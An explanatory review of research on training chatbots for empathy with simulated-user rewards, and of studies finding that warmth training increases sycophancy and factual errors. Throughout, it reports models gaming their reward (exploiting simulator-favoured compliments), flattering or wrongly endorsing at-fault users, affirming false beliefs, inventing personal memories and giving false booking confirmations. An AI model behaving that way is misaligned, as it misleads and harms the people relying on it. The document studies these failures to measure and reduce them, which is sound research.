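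The best version solved six fewer of the 500 mathematics problems than the model did before training. Its coding score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6. The training therefore did little damage to unrelated skills. None of these tests involves an upset user who would like to hear something false, so they don't measure whether the model stays accurate with such a user.

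### Users who are harder to please

One might expect demanding users to produce a better chatbot. Wang and colleagues tested this with a stricter simulator, which gives less away about the user's needs and responds well only to replies that address the hidden intention. When they showed the same selected replies to both simulators, the standard users' scores rose after 52.4% of them and the strict users' after 33.1%. They then trained models on each kind of user with PPO:

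| Training users | Model | Tested on standard users | Tested on strict users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Direct reply | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard | With reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict | Direct reply | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Strict | With reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |

The models trained on strict users did worse even when strict users tested them, so familiarity with the test can't fully explain the other models' lead. The researchers suggest that strict users give too little feedback to a model early in training. With GRPO, for example, if all four conversations with a user end with a score of zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. It might therefore help to start with easy users and make them stricter as the model improves.

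The best model also scored 20 points lower with strict users than with standard ones. The paper's appendix describes the standard users as receptive and likely to accept general encouragement in some cases even when it doesn't address their goal, so part of the 79.2 score reflects their leniency.

*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) makes a similar criticism of simulated users in general. These users often explain themselves clearly, respond constructively and accept support within a few turns, which makes chatbots look better than they are. Real people who need help may say little, resist suggestions or interpret everything that happens to them in the worst way. The student who is sure the teacher hates them could easily be one of them.

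### More praise and little advice

Wang and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to identify the strategies in the chatbot's replies throughout training. Praise and what they call deep empathy became much more frequent. In the best version, their frequency measure for deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53, while advice never exceeded 1.1 in any version. To see which strategies worked, they averaged the change in the user's score over the $N$ occasions on which the chatbot used a strategy:

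$$SC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{EmoChange}(s_i)$$

At the start of training, even empathetic strategies lowered scores on average. Praise and deep empathy later raised them. Each use of advice initially lowered scores by an average of 4 points. In the best version, advice was still rare, but its average effect was positive. The researchers conclude that the model learned when to offer advice. This is plausible, but a single reply can contain both praise and advice, and a user who is already content may tolerate advice that would have annoyed them earlier. The average doesn't separate these effects from the value of the advice.

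"Deep empathy" also covers quite different things. A reply counts if it recognises what the user really wants, agrees with the user's view or tells a story about the chatbot itself. In one example from the classification prompt, a supporter remembers crying under the quilt in the final year of school. That story might be a great comfort from a friend, but it would be false from a chatbot, because a language model never went to school. The rise in deep empathy could reflect better understanding, more agreement or more invented memories, and the total doesn't separate them.

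The reward discourages such a story only if the simulator objects to it. The same is true of undeserved praise. If the student claims to have revised for weeks and the chatbot praises their discipline, the score may rise even if the claim is implausible.

### In what sense the reward is verifiable

In mathematics, a verifiable reward comes from a program that compares the model's answer with a known solution. Wang and colleagues call their emotion score verifiable because the simulator uses explicit steps to derive each change from the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. They contrast this with a trained reward model, which outputs a number with no explanation.

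The steps make the score easier to inspect. If the student's score falls by 5, a developer can read that the student found the remark about the sigh dismissive. But the simulator is also a trained language model, and the reason it writes may be mistaken or may not be what determined the score.

Wang and colleagues also describe the scores as deterministic, which would mean that the same conversation always gets the same score. Consistency is useful in training, but it does not make the scores accurate. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high is consistent too, but someone can find the error by comparing the reading with the actual temperature. A mathematics program can likewise compare an answer with the solution. The simulated student has no feeling apart from the score, so there is nothing to compare the score with.

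Developers use the score to predict how a real person with the simulated user's background would react, and this prediction can be wrong. The score is correct by definition only for the fictional character, because the simulator's output determines what that character feels. "Simulated emotion score" would therefore describe the reward more accurately than "verifiable emotion".

DeepSeek-V3 by default simulated the users in both training and testing, so the evaluation doesn't test the prediction. The test users had new stories but the same eight hidden intentions as the training users. The score of 79.2 therefore shows that the chatbot learned to please new characters simulated by the same model. Developers face the same problem when they use one emotion classifier both to choose texts and to measure success.

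As evidence that the score is valid, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on SAGE, where the score correlated strongly with empathy ratings of individual replies and with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a psychological questionnaire about the quality of a helping relationship. The correlation with the questionnaire would link the score to human feelings if people who had taken part in the conversations answered it. If a language model answered on behalf of the simulated user, the correlation would mainly show that two model judgements agree.

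The correlation was also measured before RLVER trained a model to raise the score. The model may since have learned to exploit something this simulator scores highly, such as a certain kind of compliment, much as Meta's chatbot learned to add needless farewells.

Wang and colleagues checked for one such shortcut, writing longer replies. The best version's replies were at first shorter than those of the version without reasoning, and grew longer only after it had taken the lead in emotion scores, so length alone can't explain its success. They also had a language model rate five abilities, including insight and the quality of suggestions, and all trained versions beat the original. This different kind of rating is somewhat reassuring, but it still comes from a model and could reward the same compliments.

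*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a different research group, found a much smaller gain. It tested the released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence in difficult social situations that also uses a language model as judge. RLVER scored 61.8 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the original Qwen and 61.6 for the best of eight attempts by the original Qwen.

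This result doesn't refute the gain on the Sentient Benchmark, because the two benchmarks measure different things and the group was comparing RLVER with its own method. But it suggests that the original model was not as weak as its score of 13.3 implies. Much of the improvement may come from the model adapting to what SAGE's simulated users like. Even the difference of 1.7 points is uncertain, since Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that EQ-Bench3 scores varied by about 4 points between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

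To validate the simulator directly, researchers would need people, who could talk to the original model and the trained one without knowing which is which and report how they feel after each reply. Researchers could then give the simulator the same conversations and compare its scores with the reports. The test needs to include the trained model because a model that has learned to exploit the simulator will produce the replies on which the simulator and people disagree.

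### An audit with difficult users

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested the released models on simulated users who behave badly in *Can You Break RLVER?*. The test covers six patterns of bad behaviour, including manipulating the chatbot, escalating the conflict and pressing for unconditional validation. Its scoring scheme is designed to penalise formulaic replies. The researchers ran 480 conversations across eight combinations of model and prompt.

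The version trained with PPO and reasoning averaged 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, and none of its conversations collapsed. It also detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. RLVER's training is therefore less fragile than might be expected from the friendly simulated users it was trained on.

S K and colleagues distinguished the ability to improve a user's emotional state from the ability to track it. The trained model did not differ significantly from the untrained one at tracking (p = 0.650). This is consistent with a policy that has learned which replies improve the user's emotional state without getting better at tracking it, though it doesn't prove that the two models tracked equally well. The researchers limit their conclusion to this family of simulators and don't treat it as evidence about the model's internal understanding or its readiness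 for clinical use.

A high score with a user who demands validation is also ambiguous, because the chatbot may have calmed the user while staying honest, or it may have given in. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that the audit did not examine whether the model endorses users who are at fault.

### Comparing replies to the same message

RLVER's score partly depends on who the user is. A cheerful character may end at 80 after a mediocre conversation, while a bitter character may end at 40 after an excellent one. GRPO corrects for this by comparing whole conversations with the same user. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison for single replies. Its system, LUSTER, helps users complete practical tasks through conversation.

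LUSTER first labels the user's emotion with one of seven categories, such as "dissatisfied" or "excited". It works out what the user wants, searches a database, and chooses both an action and an emotional manner before it writes the reply. In training, it generates several alternatives from the same point in the conversation, and a simulated user reacts to each. A function $\mathcal{M}$ turns the resulting emotion $\tilde e_{t+1}$ into +1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward, called the emotion advantage, is

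$$\tilde r = \frac{\mathcal{M}(\tilde e_{t+1}) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the alternatives.

Suppose a user is furious about a lost booking, and four possible replies leave them dissatisfied, dissatisfied, dissatisfied and neutral. These reactions score −1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The reply that leads to a neutral reaction gets a reward of +1.73, even though the user is still not happy, and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four replies lead to the same reaction, the researchers discard them because they don't show which reply is better.

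The comparison removes the influence of the user's earlier mood, but it can still favour a lie, such as the false booking confirmations in Williams and colleagues' experiments. LUSTER also rewards task success over the whole conversation, which should count against such a lie because the database contains no matching booking. The student's chatbot would have no similar record of what the teacher thinks.

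Feng and colleagues report that emotional signals improved task success and users' sentiment ratings overall, but had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. The system's behaviour changed mainly when it repaired a misunderstanding, asked for clarification or closed a conversation. The accuracy result matters most for candour, because even with a reward for task success, a more pleasant system was not necessarily more accurate.

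### Rewarding each turn

A reward based on the final score is the same for every reply in a conversation. The student who wanted agreement ended at 45, so the friendly opening question would get the same reward as the two replies that lowered the score. Wang, Ma and colleagues also mention rewarding each turn with the current score, but then a reply that lowers a happy user's score from 80 to 75 would get a larger reward than one that raises an unhappy user's score from 20 to 30.

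Rewarding the change avoids both problems:

$$r_t = e_t - e_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = e_T - e_0$$

The three replies now receive rewards of +4, −5 and −4. These add up to −5, the total change in the student's score from 50 to 45, so conversations with the same starting score keep their ranking. Each reply is credited only with the change it produced.

The same formula works for needs instead of moods. Let $u_t$ be the share of the user's needs still unmet after turn $t$, and let the reward be $u_{t-1} - u_t$. Suppose the student needs to be heard, to learn whether they can retake the exam, and to decide what to do next, and each need counts for a third. A reply that explains the retake rules would get a reward of 0.33 even if the student's mood stayed the same, while a compliment would get 0.

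This brings the reward closer to considered judgement, as long as the list of needs is right. If a developer took the needs from RLVER's hidden intentions, 66 users would need to hear that they did nothing wrong. A chatbot could fully meet that need by telling them so, even if it were false.

What the user needs most can also change during a conversation. A developer could score each reply on several qualities and let the weights vary by turn:

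$$r_t = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, s_{k,t}$$

Here $s_{k,t}$ is the score for quality $k$ on turn $t$, and $w_{k,t}$ is its weight. Suppose a reply scores 0.2 for listening and 0.9 for advice. While the student is still upset, listening might have a weight of 0.8 and advice 0.2, which gives a reward of 0.34. Once the student has calmed down, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would raise the reward for the same reply to 0.69. That agrees with RLVER's finding that advice went from harmful to helpful as the model improved.

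The policy can influence when the student is judged ready for advice. If sympathy is easier to score well on, the policy may learn to keep the student talking about the injustice so that the weights never shift toward advice. A developer could guard against this by making the weights depend on the turn number, but this would rush users who need more time.

### Judging from several points of view

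It is hard to tell from a simulated user's reaction whether the chatbot understood the situation or merely sounded kind, so PERM, a method by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, scores more than the reaction. It draws on a 1981 theory by Barrett-Lennard, the psychologist the relationship questionnaire is named after. He described empathy as a cycle in which a supporter understands someone and expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in.

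In PERM, the model writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, gives three scores on a five-point scale, which PERM rescales to run from 0 to 1:

- resonation, $r_{\text{res}}$: whether the analysis identifies the user's emotion, its cause and any unstated need
- expression, $r_{\text{exp}}$: whether the reply conveys this understanding in a suitable tone
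- reception, $r_{\text{rec}}$: whether the reply would make the user feel supported

PERM combines them by their harmonic mean:

$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}$$

A single weak score lowers the harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. A charming reply based on a poor understanding of the user therefore can't score very well.

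The last judgement comes from a bystander, who asks whether the reply is clear, factually accurate and free of repetition and flattery. Its score $R_{\text{bys}}$ also runs from 0 to 1, and anything short of a perfect score reduces the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{emp}} + \lambda\,(R_{\text{bys}} - 1), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

Unlike RLVER's reward, this one explicitly covers truth and flattery. In an invented example, one reply tells the student that the teacher is unfair, and another says that a failed exam doesn't show what the teacher thinks:

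| Score | "The teacher is unfair" | "The exam doesn't show that" |
|---|---|---|
| Resonation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expression | 1 | 0.75 |
| Reception | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Bystander | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.53 | 0.64 |

The candid reply wins because the bystander marks down the other reply for its unsupported accusation. Had it given the accusing reply 0.75, that reply would have won with 0.78. The bystander sees only the student's message and the reply, not what happened in class, so it can recognise an unsupported claim but not a plausible false one. If $\lambda$ were lowered to 0.2, the accusing reply would win by 0.75 to 0.64 even with the bystander's full disapproval.

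*Echo-N1* (2025), which describes a companionship model, also combines the reward for empathy with a second one, in this case for humanlikeness. A separate reward model scores fluency, coherence and how consistently the chatbot keeps to its persona. This should prevent replies that are kind but stilted or contradictory. It could also encourage the invented memories that RLVER counts as empathy, because having a childhood makes a persona more humanlike. PERM's bystander could penalize such a memory as inaccurate, but a consistency score would fall only if the chatbot later contradicted it.

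On EQ-Bench3, PERM raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 60.1 to 66.6, compared with 61.8 for RLVER and 62.3 for a general-purpose reward model. Training the model to imitate people's replies from the same dataset lowered its score to 38.2, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute partly to how varied and noisy those replies are.

In a blinded user study, over 70% of participants preferred PERM. This is important evidence because it doesn't rely on a language model's opinion of how people feel, and blinding prevents participants from favouring a system because it is new. The result supports the claim that PERM's replies seem more empathetic to readers, but these preferences reflect satisfaction in the moment, not considered judgement.

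## Warmth, agreement and accuracy

People can prefer a reply for its empathy without checking whether it is true. To find out whether training for empathy makes models less truthful, researchers have to measure a reply's warmth, agreement with the user and accuracy separately.

### Two warm replies

Suppose a student writes, "I put in my chemistry exam that table salt is sodium nitrate, and I failed. I still think I was right. Then I shouted at the teacher in front of the class. Was that wrong?" Table salt is sodium chloride, and most people would say the student shouldn't have shouted.

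A warm and candid reply might be, "What a miserable day. I can see why you lost your temper, but table salt is sodium chloride, and shouting at her in front of everyone wasn't fair. Shall we work out what to say to her?" A warm but false reply might be, "What a miserable day! You were right about the salt, and anyone would have shouted."

Both replies are warm in the sense that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher use in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), because they lead the reader to infer friendliness and good intent. The false reply also contains factual sycophancy, which means affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. It endorses the student as well, because it clears them of blame without naming any fault.

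Factual sycophancy and endorsement can occur separately. The reply "Salt is sodium chloride, but you did nothing wrong by shouting" corrects the student's chemistry and endorses the shouting. Endorsement can also be deserved. If the student had only walked out quietly, it would be fair to say they did nothing wrong.

Readers associate warmth with agreement, but only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They found the critical replies least warm, but ratings of warmth did not keep rising with more validation, except for conflicts in personal relationships, where they rose again for the most sycophantic replies.

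Automatic measures can misclassify listening as flattery. In an experiment described in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to begin by showing that the writer had listened. An automatic check for social sycophancy then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. It might well flag the candid reply to the student too, since that reply acknowledges the miserable day.

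### Training five models to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. If the rewriting worked as intended, it changed the tone of the training data without adding falsehoods. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten replies. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten data: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

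The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to calculate whether a reply was more probable after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". People also rated the fine-tuned models' replies as warmer.

The test questions had known answers and included 500 each from a trivia quiz (TriviaQA), a set of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and medical exams (MedQA), plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers left some questions unchanged and added a sentence to others, for example to say that the user felt down or admired the model. They also tested every version with and without a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human ones.

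On average, the warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tasks. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. It also depended on what the user disclosed:

| What the user's message contains | Additional errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.24 |
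| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief, averaged over all contexts | 11 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model did not change the gap significantly.

The Oxford Internet Institute's page of the same title (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model may reply that it is fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

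Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap in errors when users stated false beliefs. Across the same contexts, the warm models already made about 7.6 points more errors when users stated no belief, so the false beliefs added only about 3.4 points.

### Why the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points

The study's abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, although none of the averages for the four tasks reaches 10. It doesn't specify which results the range covers. The detailed results that the researchers released before publication suggest an answer, because they differ greatly between models:

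| Additional errors, in points | Question only | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

These figures average over the four tasks, so a single task can show a larger increase. The range in the abstract describes the worse combinations of model, task and message. GPT-4o falls below that range, staying under 10 points in every column, and sadness alone did not widen its gap. For an ordinary question to an average warm model, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

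Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm false beliefs. This is a relative increase, which sounds larger than the change in percentage points. If an original model affirmed 25 out of 100 false beliefs, a 40% increase would bring the number to 35, a rise of ten percentage points.

### What the controls rule out

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on school mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. This suggests that general damage from fine-tuning does not explain their errors. Llama-8B was the exception. It lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so general damage may explain part of its results.

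The warm replies may also have contained more errors because they were shorter. They averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. Each 100 characters made a difference of 0.32 points, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

To test whether the conversations or the fine-tuning process caused the warm models' errors, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the same replies in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). They then fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the cold replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. In 79% of the test conditions, the cold model made significantly fewer errors than the warm one. Fine-tuning on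 these conversations therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

The cold models are an imperfect control because cold replies are also more concise and direct, which may improve accuracy and offset some damage from the fine-tuning. A third version, trained on the original replies without changing their tone, would have shown whether that happened. The researchers also did not train cold versions of Llama-8B or Mistral-Small.

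In the last control experiment, the models were instructed to be warm, with no change to their weights. Accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs, but the effects were generally smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Since the weights did not change, damage from fine-tuning can't explain these losses.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection between warmth and agreement from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship. If warm wording and reluctance to contradict occur together in human text, training that increases one may increase the other. The study doesn't test this explanation directly.

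The researchers say they don't know how large the effect is in commercial chatbots. Companies may use more sophisticated training that balances warmth and accuracy, and users may rarely combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question. But companion apps may train on much more intimate conversations than this study used.

### A reply about the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied the missing control. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and made three training sets: one with the original replies, one with warm rewrites, and one whose tone varied with the subject. They used these to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. On three tests that both studies used, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

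| Test | Llama, original tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, original tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

On average, the models lost 6.3 points with the original tone and 5.9 with the warm one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than warmth.

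This objection is serious for small models, because a developer who saw only the results for the warm versions would wrongly blame warmth for losses that occur without it. The objection is weaker for Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. Their cold versions were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones, but stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. If those conversations inevitably damaged a model, the cold versions should have lost accuracy too, unless their directness offset the damage.

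Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely. A warm model that picks the right option from a list may still avoid contradicting a user in conversation. Their test of sycophancy could hardly detect a decline, because the three models already agreed with the user in about 94 to 96% of cases before training.

Some of the reply's own evidence supports the claim that warmth can reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any fine-tuning, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. But the same instruction raised Llama's score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to reason. Llama's score in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22% with the same instruction. The effect on accuracy evidently depends on the model and the task.

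The researchers also placed sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after 1,664 test questions. The additions lowered the original Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. On a test of honesty under pressure, both original models and all four fine-tuned versions scored higher with the additions than without them. These gains seem to conflict with the finding that sadness makes warm models less accurate. But the reply leaves the effect of sadness on models like those in the *Nature* study largely untested, because its main results pool four emotions and its fine-tuned models learned from a different dataset, designed to match the test subjects.

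### Changing only the share of users who seek validation

Ibrahim and colleagues found early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily in personal disputes, which have no answer key. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, by Zhang and colleagues, examined how RLVER's simulated users affect this tendency. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times and varied only the share of simulated users who privately seek validation, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% (RLVER's own mix) or 50%.

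They then gave each model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had blamed the poster in half of the cases and cleared the poster in the rest. Two language models judged whether each reply endorsed the poster. To check the judges, two people labelled 150 of the replies. On the 132 replies where the two people agreed, one judge matched their label in 97% of cases and the other in 96%.

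The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34 to 36%. Each ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points according to one judge and 4.4 according to the other.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Some posts ended with a request such as "Please be honest with me: if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly." Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 11.1 points when they made such a request and by 12.7 points when they didn't. The request hardly helped with the original model either, reducing its endorsements by at most 4 points.

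Results varied widely between training runs. With 24.6% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 13.4 points in one run and 6.4 in another. With 50%, it rose by 10.6 and 20.9 points. The trend over all ten runs is clear, but a single run is weak evidence of the effect of a particular share.

Zhang and colleagues also tested other explanations. Models trained with more validation-seekers moved further from the original model, but the share of validation-seekers still mattered among models at the same distance. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that saw neither the user's goal nor the emotion score. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, the 50% mix led to 13.1 points more endorsement than the 0% mix under this rating, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion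 score. The rating model could see users' pleased or displeased messages, so their hidden wishes could still influence the reward.

### A lower bar or poorer discrimination

A model could endorse more people who are at fault because it has become worse at distinguishing them from people who are not, or because it distinguishes them as well as before but requires less evidence to endorse anyone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these possibilities.

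Suppose that the model gives every post an innocence score and endorses the poster if the score exceeds a cutoff. Posters who did nothing wrong have higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the groups. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then

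$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, and $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, where $z(0.5)$ is 0 and larger shares give larger values.

The original Qwen model endorsed 61% of the posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. Since $z(0.61)$ is 0.28 and $z(0.34)$ is −0.41, $d'$ is 0.69 and $c$ is about 0.07. According to one judge, raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46. If $d'$ stays at 0.69, the new rates follow from $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. The table compares this with an invented case in which $c$ stays the same and $d'$ falls by half:

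| Case | $d'$ | $c$ | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.69 | 0.07 | 61% | 34% |
| Lower criterion | 0.69 | −0.39 | 77% | 52% |
| Poorer discrimination | 0.35 | 0.07 | 54% | 41% |

A lower criterion raises both rates. Poorer discrimination would bring them closer together, so people who did nothing wrong would get less support.

Zhang and colleagues found that training lowered the criterion. Discrimination had risen slightly by the end of training, by 0.12 according to one judge and 0.06 according to the other. The trained model therefore gave both deserved and undeserved support more often. If half of all posters are at fault, the calculation above implies that 64% of the people the original model endorses deserve it, compared with 60% after the criterion falls. The student who shouted would be more likely to be told they did nothing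 wrong, but that answer would be slightly weaker evidence that it was true.

### When the model knows what the user wants

The shift affected everyone partly because the model could not see users' goals during training. Predicting a user's goal from their opening message gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the model had little basis for endorsing only the users who would reward it.

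Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with the goal stated, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. The model then mostly learned to target its endorsements according to the goal, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot targeted vulnerable users. When the stated goal was validation, it endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not they were at fault. With other goals, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the original model did. Some of the effect still extended to posters who asked for honesty, with endorsement of those at fault rising by about 3.5 points.

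Stating the goal changed who received endorsements, but it did not make the endorsements correspond more closely to who was at fault. It would also be impractical as a remedy, because few people tell a chatbot that they want reassurance regardless of the facts.

### Released models and blind spots in benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested six usable models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five models endorsed them more often than their original versions did, according to both judges. The increase was 3 to 6 points for the GRPO version of RLVER, while one judge found a rise from 30% to 64% for Kardia-R1. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. These comparisons can't isolate the cause because the released models differ from their originals in training data, reward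 and method.

Existing benchmarks did not reveal the change in the researchers' own models. When warm replies also named the poster's fault, one measure of validation still counted 73 to 92% of them as validating, so it mainly measured warmth. The trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on a test of factual sycophancy, although they endorsed at-fault posters 6 to 25 points more often. EQ-Bench 3 scores did not rise or fall consistently with the share of validation-seekers. To detect the change, developers need to test models separately on people who are at fault and people who are not, and include some who ask for honesty.

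The main experiments used only one small model and one family of simulated users, and tested only single replies to English posts. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, also endorsed more at-fault posters after training with users who were 50% validation-seekers, but its endorsement rate also rose by 6 points in one run without any such users. The forum's verdicts are only a rough standard of fault, since a crowd hears one side of a dispute and may judge that side harshly.

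### Penalising agreement

Preference data can push a model towards agreement even without simulated users. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse replies to users who state a false belief. Under weak training pressure, the model agrees with that belief more often if the original model's agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than its correcting replies.

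To see how often this happens, the researchers took a set of factual questions, each with a false belief attached, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more replies, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and decreased on the others.

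They propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the original model's agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting replies. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

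In the first section's example, the original model blamed the teacher in 20% of its replies. The reply blaming the teacher had a reward of 2 and the candid reply had a reward of 1, so training with $\beta = 1$ raised the share to 40%. If the teacher is fair, the penalty is $\log(e^2/e^1) = 1$. This lowers the first reply's reward to 1, the same as the candid reply's, so the share stays at 20% after training.

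The formula prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but the original 20% remains. Developers would also need to know which users hold false beliefs and have a reliable detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector can learn to exploit its errors, for example by implying agreement without stating it. They proved that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in a full training run.

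Zhang and colleagues trained with two penalties, and both gave inconsistent results. The first penalised endorsement of users who wanted to reflect. It lowered endorsement in one run, raised it in another and had mixed effects in a third. The second took fault into account. It removed endorsement of at-fault posters in one run, reduced it in another and failed in a third. The researchers therefore recommend neither as a fix. They suggest auditing the mix of simulated users and adding some who reward a chatbot for challenging them. Their results support the audit more directly than the addition, because removing validation-seekers kept Qwen at its original rate. They have not shown that adding challenge-seekers would lower that rate.

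### Changing the examples

Another approach is to train on better examples of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies that disagree warmly and honestly, as skilled therapists do, but haven't tested this. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar method that pairs messages from disagreeable users with warm replies. The resulting models were safer than models with ordinary warmth training and still warmer than the originals, though their general knowledge scores fell modestly.

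The paper's explanation is that warmth and compliance correspond to similar directions in a model's activations, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other. The new examples would separate the two. The measurements only partly support this explanation. In three of four models, training with the new examples left the directions less similar than ordinary warmth training did, but ordinary warmth training also made them less similar than they had been in the original models. The study measured safety-relevant compliance, so the gains it found may not extend to ordinary factual errors.

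Shi and colleagues tried to match the tone to the task. They collected 4,803 examples and assigned a direct tone to mathematics, logic and law, a firm one to questions that invite sycophancy, a professional one to medicine and safety, and a warm one to emotional support. The trained models scored 7 to 29 points higher on the honesty test than a uniformly warm version. But even the most improved model, Llama, resisted sycophancy in only 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%. The uniformly warm version scored higher for empathy in nearly all comparisons.

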